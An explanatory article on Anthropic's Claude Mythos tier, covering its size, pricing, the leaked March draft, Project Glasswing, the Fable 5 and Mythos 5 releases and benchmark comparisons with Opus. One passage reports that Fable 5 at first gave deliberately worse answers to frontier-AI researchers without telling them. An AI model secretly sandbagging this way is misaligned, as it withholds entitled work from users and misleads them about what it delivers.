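# Claude Mythos: Anthropic's Model Tier Above Opus, Its Cost and Its Size

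## Anthropic's model sizes and the terms used to compare them

Claude Mythos is a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write its own) from the American AI company Anthropic. It was the first model in a new class above Opus, previously the company's top class. On March 26, 2026, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) revealed in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, the company called the new class Capybara and described it as larger and more expensive than Opus.

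Anthropic had kept to the same three model tiers since March 2024 and routinely released new versions within them, such as Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos added a fourth tier above Opus, which suggested a model that took more computing power to build and would cost customers more to use. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so outsiders have been trying to estimate how much bigger Mythos is. Their estimates rely on a few terms that are easy to mix up.

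### The range in March 2026

The three tiers date from Claude 3, which Anthropic released as a set of three models. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* presents Opus as the most capable, Sonnet as a combination of skill and speed, and Haiku as the fastest and least expensive. The names match this order, since a haiku is a three-line poem and an opus is a major work. Two years later, Nolan described the same arrangement, with Opus as the largest size on sale, Sonnet as slightly faster and cheaper but less capable, and Haiku as the smallest and cheapest.

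| Tier | Price in March 2024 (Claude 3) | Newest model in March 2026 | Its price | Its speed, as Anthropic rates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | $0.25/$1.25 | Haiku 4.5 | $1/$5 | Fastest |
| Sonnet | $3/$15 | Sonnet 4.6 | $3/$15 | Fast |
| Opus | $15/$75 | Opus 4.6 | $5/$25 | Moderate |

These are list prices in dollars per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The figure before the slash is for text the customer sends, and the figure after it is for text the model produces. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the 2024 prices at launch in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*. The newer prices and the speed ratings come from Anthropic's *Models overview* as of May 2026.

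Opus 4.6 was the best model Anthropic had released. Anthropic announced it on February 5, 2026, as an upgrade to "our smartest model". It was also close to the best from any company. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, ranks it second of 156 on the group's capability index at the time of release.

### Tier, version and released model

In the name "Claude Opus 4.6", "Opus" is the tier, a size and price class, and "4.6" is the version, a place in a sequence of releases. Together they identify one released model with a fixed set of learned numbers. Under the pattern in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, programmers call this model with the ID `claude-opus-4-6` and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 with `claude-sonnet-4-6`. Anthropic does not change the model behind an ID, and it gives an improved model a new one. It does sometimes change the software around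 the model, such as the safety filters, so behavior can shift slightly even when the model is the same.

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are separate models in different tiers, and their shared version number does not indicate the size of either. They came out in the same month, Opus at $5/$25 and Sonnet at $3/$15.

The tiers also don't advance together. According to IBM's history of the Claude models, Anthropic released a 3.5 Sonnet and a 3.5 Haiku but never a 3.5 Opus, and version 3.7 existed only as a Sonnet. Anthropic once replaced 3.5 Sonnet with a better model without changing the number. In March 2026 the newest Haiku was still 4.5. Anthropic seems aware that people read too much into the labels. Its software can report which "line" a model belongs to (Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both return "opus"), and the November 2026 edition of its *Models overview* advises programmers to use that field instead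 of guessing from the name.

A newer model in a lower tier can also beat an older model from the tier above. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, its programming tool, users preferred it 59% of the time to Opus 4.5, which had been the company's best model three months earlier. Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6 for work that needed the deepest reasoning. So a "5" in the name of a later model shows its place in the order of releases, not its parameter count.

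### Parameters and experts

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Some of them form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers the model can calculate with. A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government program, has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens and represents each one with 7,168 numbers, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Its table therefore has about 1.17 billion parameters (163,840 × 7,168), less than 0.2% of the model's 688 billion.

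In a dense model, the simplest design, every token passes through all of the model. A mixture of experts splits much of the model into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. A.X K2 routes each token to eight of 256 experts, plus one more that always runs. Its active parameters, the ones used to process any one token, number 33 billion, or about 5% of its 688 billion total parameters.

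Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has an even wider gap between total and active parameters. NVIDIA describes it as having 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, so under 4% are active. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that each token uses 16 of the model's 896 experts. Kimi K3 is four times the size of A.X K2 by total parameters, but about three times the size by active parameters.

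The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs, since all the experts have to be ready in case the router picks them. Either number can change without the other. Between A.X K1 and A.X K2, the developers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 but kept the active parameters at 33 billion. When a company calls a model "larger" without giving details, it may mean only that the total has grown.

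### Tokens, and the difference between training and serving

Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 characters of English. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer ones split into several. Anthropic's short tutorial *Tokens* counts five tokens in the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." because "tokenizer" splits in two and the full stop counts as one.

Models differ in how they split text into tokens, which affects price comparisons. According to Anthropic's overview, a million tokens is about 750,000 words for Opus 4.6 but about 555,000 for its successor, Opus 4.7. Both models cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the price per word rose by roughly a third with Opus 4.7.

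A single "price per token" doesn't describe a model well, because Anthropic charges separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. In every row of the table above, output costs five times as much as input. At the Opus 4.6 rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), summarizing a 10,000-token report in 1,000 tokens costs 5 cents for input and 2.5 cents for output, or 7.5 cents in total. Expanding a 1,000-token outline into a 10,000-token report costs 25.5 cents, more than three times as much, although both jobs use 11,000 tokens.

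A company spends money first on training a model and then on serving it. In training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text while the company adjusts its parameters, and the company then trains it further to be a useful assistant. Serving means running the finished model to answer customers' requests, and it is what customers pay for directly. Most of the training cost comes once per model, while serving costs something for every token. For example, if a company spent $1 billion on training a model and $4 in hardware and electricity on each million tokens it served, serving a trillion tokens would cost $4 million, a tiny fraction of the training cost. Serving 250 trillion tokens would cost as much as training. A model can therefore be "expensive" to train or to serve, and Anthropic's price list doesn't directly measure either cost, because Anthropic decides how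 much to charge above (or below) what it spends on serving.

### What "larger" means without a parameter count

Anthropic has not published a parameter count for Opus 4.6 or any of the models above it. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University (CRFM) grades AI companies on how much they disclose, and the December 2025 edition of its index covered Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives no credit for basic model properties and lists the parameter count, architecture and computing power used in training as proprietary. Anthropic did not submit this report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) names Anthropic among six companies whose reports the index team prepared.

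Anthropic also did not disclose the parameter count or architecture of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 when it released them in June 2026, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. This is normal for the industry. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) points out that if one model outperforms another and their sizes are unknown, nobody can tell whether the better one has better methods and data or simply many more parameters. Nikolić also suspects a commercial motive, because a parameter count would let outsiders check what a model costs to run.

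Anthropic's use of "larger" therefore ranks its models by size without showing how much they differ. If Opus 4.6 had a trillion parameters (a hypothetical figure), models with 1.1 trillion and 10 trillion would both be larger. It is also unclear whether Anthropic means total or active parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, and Nikolić both try to estimate sizes from the outside by testing how much a model has memorized, but they get only rough ranges and lower bounds.

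### When size, price, capability and access disagree

At any one time, size, price and capability mostly rise together from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but they don't keep moving together over time. People use "tier" as if the three always rose together, and treat access separately.

Price is the clearest case. In March 2024 Opus cost 60 times as much as Haiku, and in March 2026 it cost five times as much. Haiku's price had quadrupled, and Opus's had fallen by two thirds, from $15/$75 for Opus 4.1 to $5/$25 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have made Opus smaller, found cheaper ways to run it, or accepted a thinner margin, and the price list doesn't show which. Anthropic's November 2026 overview lists Opus 4.1 at nearly twice the price of Claude Fable 5.2, the newest general-release model from the tier above Opus.

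Comparisons based on capability go out of date even faster. Opus 4.6 entered Epoch AI's index in second place and later ranked 42nd of 248, although neither the model nor its tier had changed.

Differences in access have recently made Anthropic's models harder to compare. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the new tier to reach customers, called it "our most capable frontier model to date". Yet in May the company's overview still recommended an Opus model as its most capable for complex reasoning and agentic coding. A note underneath listed Mythos Preview as an invitation-only model for defensive cybersecurity work. The overview evidently ranked only the models that ordinary customers could buy. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are names for the same underlying model, so they differ in access but not in size. Fable has extra safeguards and is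 open to general customers, while Mythos goes to selected organizations.

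## What the leaked draft said about the new tier

### How the draft became public

Anthropic kept the blog posts, images and documents for its website in a central store that anyone could query without a login. The site's content management system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, the company appeared to have forgotten to do this for some documents, so a person with the right technical knowledge could retrieve unpublished pages.

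Two security researchers found and reviewed the material independently of each other. One was Roy Paz, who works for LayerX Security. The other, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, assessed it at Fortune's request and counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftovers such as old banners and logos, but one was a draft blog post about a new model. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on Thursday, March 26, and Anthropic closed the store to the public. That night Fortune ran two articles by Nolan, one on the security lapse and one on the model. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up the system and said its own AI tools were not involved.

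The draft was nearly a finished web page, with headings and a publication date, which suggested to Nolan that it was part of a planned product launch. Nolan's article on the model quotes some of the draft and paraphrases the rest, including everything about cost.

### A tier "larger and more intelligent" than Opus

In a single sentence of the draft, Anthropic called Capybara "a new name for a new tier of model" and described the tier as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", which had been the company's most powerful models until then.

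Anthropic had released two new versions of Opus since November 2025 and could have called this model Opus 5. Creating a separate tier implied that Opus would continue below it as a cheaper option, which it did. When Anthropic opened the new tier to general customers in June, its next most capable model was Claude Opus 4.8.

The sentence calls the model "larger" and "more intelligent" but doesn't say how much of the improvement came from size. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to "specific human research advances" and withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive. It was arguing that AI had not greatly sped up its research, so it had no particular reason to discuss size. Still, the passage suggests that the model was more than a scaled-up Opus.

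The plural "Opus models" may matter too. Read literally, it means the new model was larger than every Opus, including the 2024 version that cost $15/$75. Anthropic may have made Opus smaller before cutting its price to $5/$25, which is one possible explanation for the cut. If so, a model would have to be larger to exceed every Opus than to exceed Opus 4.6 alone. But the phrase comes from a product announcement, and its writer may have meant only the models then on sale.

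### "Dramatically higher scores"

In the draft, Anthropic compared the new model with Opus 4.6, "our previous best model", and reported "dramatically higher scores" in software coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, among other areas. The passages Nolan quotes include no figures and don't name the tests.

Opus 4.6 was a strong model to compare against. At its launch seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it held the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks done by typing commands. It also led other companies' top models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. It had more room to improve in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 had helped Mozilla find security flaws in its Firefox browser, but it turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts.

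However, a model could beat Opus 4.6 by a fair margin in coding and still only match a competitor. By April 7, Anthropic's own comparison showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, at 75.1% to 65.4%, although OpenAI had used a different test setup. In the passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic claimed to lead the whole industry in only one area, writing that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

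Whether Mythos scored "dramatically" higher than Opus 4.6 also depended on the test. In the results Anthropic published in April, its lead on academic tests alone ranged from less than 2 percentage points on a multilingual test of 57 subjects to 55 points on a mathematics olympiad. Opus 4.6 already scored 91% on the multilingual test, so no model could have beaten it there by much.

### Whether training was complete

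Anthropic also wrote in the draft that it had finished training Claude Mythos, which it called "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Training may still have been under way when Anthropic wrote this, because companies write launch posts in advance and word them to be true on the day of publication.

According to the system card, Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of the model on February 24, 2026. That was 19 days after it launched Opus 4.6, then its best public model, and 30 days before the leak. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

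The February version was not the final one. Anthropic saves copies of a model at several points in training, and the system card describes reckless behavior in earlier versions that the company later addressed, so some training probably took place after February 24. By late March the model was at least far enough along for outside customers to test, which is consistent with the draft. The public evidence doesn't establish the exact day training ended.

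### Two statements about cost

Nolan reports that the draft described the new tier as more expensive than Opus, and the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

These two statements probably concern different amounts of money. Nolan mentions the first while explaining how Anthropic markets its tiers, so it probably means that customers would pay more. The second concerns what Anthropic would spend on computing power to answer requests.

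Neither statement includes a number. "More expensive than Opus" would have been true at $6/$30 or at $100/$500. In April, Anthropic announced a price of $25/$125 for Mythos Preview, five times that of Opus 4.6, which confirms that the new tier is more expensive, as the draft said.

It is also unclear whether "expensive to run" refers to the cost per token or the cost per task. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so a model that costs three times as much per token but needs a third as many tokens would cost the same per task. The phrase fits a model with more active parameters than Opus, but we can't infer from it how many more.

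### Early access, with defenders first

Anthropic planned a cautious release that would begin with a small group of early users. Most of the explanation Nolan quotes concerns cybersecurity. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to understand the model's near-term risks in that field, beyond what its own testing could show, and to share the results so that defenders could prepare. It would give organizations early access to provide "a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases", meaning the software they write and maintain.

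The head start makes sense because attackers and defenders both need much the same ability to find flaws in programs. If defenders get a capable model first, they can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic expected the advantage to be temporary. It warned in the draft of "an upcoming wave of models" that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

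Anthropic had reason for concern before Mythos. Opus 4.6 could already find unknown flaws in software that companies were using. In February, OpenAI had for the first time rated one of its models, GPT-5.3-Codex, "high capability" for cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had also discovered a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

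Anthropic followed the plan closely. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that the company was giving Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

The draft contained two reasons to hold the model back, its running cost and its hacking ability, and Nolan's account doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic later said it restricted the model "largely" because of its cybersecurity skills. That may well be right, but a small release would also suit a company with an expensive model and limited computing power.

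### Capybara and Mythos

Anthropic used the names Mythos and Capybara inconsistently in the draft. It called the new model Claude Mythos and the new tier Capybara, so Mythos would belong to Capybara as Opus 4.6 belongs to Opus. But it also wrote of "preparing to release Claude Capybara" and credited Capybara with the higher test scores, as if that were the model's name.

On March 26, Nolan concluded that the two names appeared to refer to the same model. Five days later, in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, Nolan (2026) was more definite, writing that Anthropic used both names internally, according to the draft. Quartz also reported that both names seemed to refer to a single model.

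The overlap has at least two possible explanations. Claude model names include the tier, so people could call the first model in a Capybara tier "Claude Capybara". Or Anthropic may have been choosing between two names and left some of each in the text. The March reports don't settle which is right. The second explanation is appealing because a capybara, a large South American rodent, doesn't fit well with a haiku, a sonnet and an opus. Mythos fits much better, and Anthropic later explained it as Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative".

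The March 31 article reported a second accident, in which Anthropic published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code. Paz told Fortune that the code was further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch a model internally named Capybara. Paz also thought the company was likely to offer a "fast" and a "slow" version, because the model seemed to have a larger context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Paz, an outsider, inferred this from the software around the model. The leak did not expose the model's parameters, and the two versions Anthropic launched in June differ in their safeguards.

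In the Project Glasswing announcement, Anthropic used only the name Mythos for both the model and the tier, and called models in the tier "Mythos-class models". The press did the same. In June, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) referred to a "Mythos-tier" model and did not mention Capybara. References in March 2026 to the Capybara tier effectively mean the tier that Anthropic now calls Mythos-class.

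### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic answered Fortune's questions on March 26 through a spokesperson. The statement was much narrower than the draft.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft, as Nolan reported it | Anthropic's spokesperson, as Nolan quoted the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Claude Mythos, also Capybara | Not mentioned |
| Place in the range | A new tier above Opus | Not mentioned |
| Size | Larger than the Opus models | Not mentioned |
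| Ability | "By far the most powerful" it had developed | "A step change" and the most capable to date |
| Training | Complete | "We're developing" the model |
| Cost | More expensive than Opus, and expensive to run | Not mentioned |
| Access | Early access, focused on cyber defenders | A small group of early access customers |

The spokesperson described "a general purpose model with meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". The draft listed the same three areas in stronger language. "General purpose" is a useful addition because the draft's many warnings about hacking could have made the model seem like a specialized security tool.

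Anthropic also described early access differently. Its spokesperson said that the company was being deliberate about the release because of the model's abilities, but called testing with a few customers "standard practice across the industry". The spokesperson did not mention a head start for defenders or the expense of running the model. Anthropic later confirmed the testing, writing on April 7 that many Project Glasswing partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

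Some later accounts don't clearly separate the spokesperson's statement from the draft. Quartz reported that Anthropic had confirmed testing a model called "Claude Mythos". That inference is reasonable, since the spokesperson was answering questions about a draft that used the name, but in the words Nolan quotes, the spokesperson confirmed a model without naming it. The phrase "a step change", which Fortune used in its headline, comes from the spokesperson in Nolan's article, not from the draft.

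Anthropic acknowledged that the files were its own, describing them as "early drafts of content considered for publication". The draft is therefore good evidence of what the company was planning to announce in March, but weaker evidence of its final claims, since companies revise drafts and the tier's name later changed.

Anthropic later confirmed that the tier exists. Its *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of a page that reproduces the standing instructions for its chatbot, includes an English text dated June 9. The text places Claude Fable 5 in a new Mythos-class tier that "sits above Claude Opus in capability". The draft had also ranked the tier by size, but that claim doesn't appear in the instructions.

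### What the March reports did not contain

Nolan's three articles from March and the Quartz article describe the model's size only by comparing it with Opus. They don't give a parameter count, the model's design, the computing power Anthropic used to train it, or a price in dollars.

They also have no release date. The draft had a publication date, but Nolan does not give it, and Quartz reported that Anthropic had not yet scheduled a public launch. These facts are compatible, since Anthropic could have planned to announce early access on that date and leave general release for later.

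The name "Mythos 5" does not appear in any of the four articles. The highest version number on a Claude model at the time was 4.6, and the draft's names for the new model, as Nolan reported them, had no number. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, more than ten weeks after the leak. The March reports support neither the name nor the parameter count in the online claim of a 10-trillion-parameter "Claude Mythos 5".

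## How the tier was released and how far it stood above Opus

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic released the first model of the new tier, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, twelve days after the leak. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use them. The partners included large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* puts the company's contribution at up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

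Members could use the model only for cybersecurity, even though Anthropic had built it for general use. Anthropic said the model's hacking skill came directly from its broader skill with code, since a model that understands complex software can also find its weak points. Automated monitors watched for misuse, such as building computer worms, but didn't block anything, so that defenders could work freely. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it planned to block such misuse in models for the general public.

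Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, and the model's system card was the company's first for a model not on general sale. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic opened the tier to ordinary customers with Claude Fable 5. The same day, it gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with different safeguards.

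When a customer sends Fable 5 a request, separate AI systems called classifiers check it for signs of hacking, risky biology or chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a classifier flags the request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the customer gets a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, but found that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic turned off the cybersecurity classifiers for Mythos 5.

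*Behold Mythos!* reports that another early restriction made Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers to people working on cutting-edge AI, without telling them. After developers and researchers objected, Anthropic quickly changed the system so that it openly refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model.

The names therefore refer to safeguard settings, and Anthropic did not always use them consistently. In its June announcement, it planned to offer biologists a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions. It called this version Mythos 5 in one place and Fable 5 with those safeguards removed in another.

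Mythos 5 was a different model from Mythos Preview. In its system card, Anthropic (2026) called Mythos 5 and Fable 5 two configurations of "a new large language model". Anthropic wrote that users would find it "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases, at less than half the price. Since the company doesn't publish sizes, the June model could be larger or smaller than the one in the leaked draft. The draft described a model larger than Opus, but that description applies only to the model Anthropic had in March.

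On June 12, Anthropic suspended access to both models. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives. Anthropic later restored access to both. Mythos 5 came back after the US government lifted export controls and approved the model's return to a set of American organizations.

Anthropic updated the pair to version 5.1 on September 1 and to 5.2 on November 9, keeping the same arrangement each time. In the 5.1 system card, it wrote that it was releasing the model in two forms "as with previous models in this class". The price stayed the same with 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and fell by a fifth with 5.2. By then, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos through verification programs.

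"Mythos" now has two meanings. "Mythos-class" replaced "Capybara" as the name of the tier and covers every model in it, including Fable. "Claude Mythos" is the restricted product within that tier, so the name does not cover Fable 5.2.

Anthropic never released a Mythos 2, 3 or 4, so Mythos 5 was not the fifth Mythos model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5 as the start of the company's "5th model generation", which also includes Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The name "Mythos 5" had circulated online before Anthropic used it.

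### Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6

The best evidence of how far the tier first stood above Opus is the system card for Mythos Preview. It summarizes 14 results comparing the model with Opus 4.6, then the newest Opus. Mythos Preview scored better on all 14, by a median of about 15 percentage points. The table below shows seven of them, along with the better score from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro where Anthropic had one.

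| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 80.8% | 93.9% | 80.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make larger and harder fixes | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% |
| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for a mathematics olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| GraphWalks | Trace links through a very long text | 38.7% | 80.0% | 21.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 40.0% | 56.8% | 44.4% |
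| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 72.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 94.3% |

The largest gap, on the olympiad, is mostly due to Opus 4.6 being weak at proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on it, so Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's previous model but only slightly ahead of the best one available. The SWE-bench Pro result is more impressive, because Mythos Preview beat the best rival by 20 points.

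Mythos Preview also used far fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts online. It used about 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6, and scored slightly higher, at 86.9% against 83.7%.

Anthropic chose these tests and ran its own models on them, mostly at the highest effort setting. It took its rivals' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. Some of the gaps depend on its grading. Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview itself and Google's Gemini judged the olympiad proofs. Anthropic counted the lowest of the three scores, which limits the bias from using its own models as judges, and Gemini found no issues in 58 of the 60 solutions. The group that runs the public version of the olympiad test had measured Opus 4.6 at 47.0%, nearly 5 points higher than Anthropic did.

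Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by about 25 points without tools on CharXiv, a chart-reading test, but part of that gap comes from how the test was graded. Anthropic had changed its grading procedure and found that one of the changes noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score but made little difference to other models.

A model can also do well on a test because it saw the answers in training. To check this for SWE-bench, Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview seemed most likely to have memorized. At the cutoff Anthropic chose, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so memorization can't explain most of the lead.

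The system card also includes a test by an external partner, who gave both models a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution that depended on five insights. Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do what Mythos Preview did. However, this was only one task, and it gave unusually clear feedback on whether an idea worked.

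### The capability index

Anthropic also combined hundreds of tests into one score, because gaps on individual tests don't give an overall measure. It adapted the method from the capability index of Epoch AI, the research group that had ranked Opus 4.6 second when that model was released.

The method, item response theory, is also common in exam design. It gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results. In its usual form, the formula is:

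expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply the score rises as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. Above that point, each step in capability adds fewer points, because no score can exceed 100%. If SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro had the same *a*, the 13-point gain in the table on the first would therefore be a slightly larger step in capability than the 24-point gain on the second.

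Anthropic's version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the tests are Anthropic's own. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the scores or compare them directly with Epoch AI's.

The index is least precise for models as capable as Mythos Preview. Most of the tests were too easy for it, and an easy test can show that a model is above a certain level but not how far above. Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were "quite large".

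Anthropic then checked whether its models were improving faster than before. It plotted the score of each record-setting Claude model by date, split the history into an earlier and a later part, and fitted a line to each. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three models Anthropic used as the dividing point. The range is wide partly because the later line was fitted to very few models. Anthropic didn't know whether the acceleration would continue.

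### Eight months of progress in two

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article from an AI forecasting newsletter that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, converts the index into months of progress. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview two months apart. The title's estimate is that the same improvement would have taken more than eight months at the earlier pace, though the article's opening gives a looser figure of half a year. Neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI made this calculation.

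"About eight months" is a fair reading of Anthropic's chart, but given the error bars, it could easily be off by a few months. Anthropic's report on the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, puts the earlier trend at about 13.6 index points a year, as quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Measured off the chart, the jump is a little over 8 points, or about seven and a half months of progress at that pace.

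The "in two" part is weaker. Two months passed between the launches, but Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days after the launch of Opus 4.6, so the company must have been working on both models at once for some time. Launch dates depend on when a company decides to release each model, so the time between them doesn't measure the speed of its research.

Opus 4.7 did not show a jump like Mythos Preview's. According to the same comment, it landed about 1 point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. This fits the idea that the new tier's larger size accounted for much of the jump. It isn't proof, because Anthropic credited human research advances and may not have used all of them in Opus 4.7. The commenter instead concluded that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve Opus, but also raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained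 Opus 4.7 on Mythos's output. If so, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the trend without that training.

### Opus catches up

The gap to Opus narrowed quickly. In April, Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 24 points on SWE-bench Pro. By June the lead had fallen to 11 points, with Fable 5 scoring 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scoring 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Opus had gained nearly 16 points in those two months, and the new tier had gained 2.5.

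In June, the outside research firm Artificial Analysis also found a modest gap. It ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, but only four points ahead of Opus 4.8, as *Behold Mythos!* reports. Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

In July, Anthropic released Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says it comes "close to the frontier intelligence" of Fable 5, but it did better than Fable 5 on some tests. Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult software tasks. On a test of operating a computer, it surpassed Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. On CursorBench, another coding test, Opus 5 scored 70 and Fable 5 scored 70.5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below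 Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5 as the most capable model, although it often gave wrong answers when it could have admitted uncertainty.

The lead kept changing hands in the months that followed. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, went further and concluded that its benchmark results largely exceeded those of Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much per token. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and published results for all three models together. These are about half of them:

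| Test | Fable 5.1 (September 1) | Opus 5.5 (September 22) | Fable 5.2 (November 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
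| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work), rubric | 61.5% | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work), Elo | 1669 | 1800 | 1785 |

Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on 14 of the 15 scores Anthropic published, and Fable 5.2 then beat Opus 5.5 on 14 of 15. Some of the higher tier's scores, such as those in cybersecurity, come from Mythos because Fable's safeguards would have interfered.

Opus 5.5 still leads on only one score, an Elo rating, and the lead is small. Elo ratings are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point advantage means that judges would prefer the work of Opus 5.5 about 52% of the time. When graders scored the same kind of work against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, Fable 5.2 came out 5 points ahead.

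Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by about 2 points on computer use and more than 25 on robotics, and it scored almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Its median lead across the 14 percentage scores is between 8 and 9 points, compared with about 15 for Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6. But the two comparisons share almost no tests, so this is only a rough sign that the gap has narrowed.

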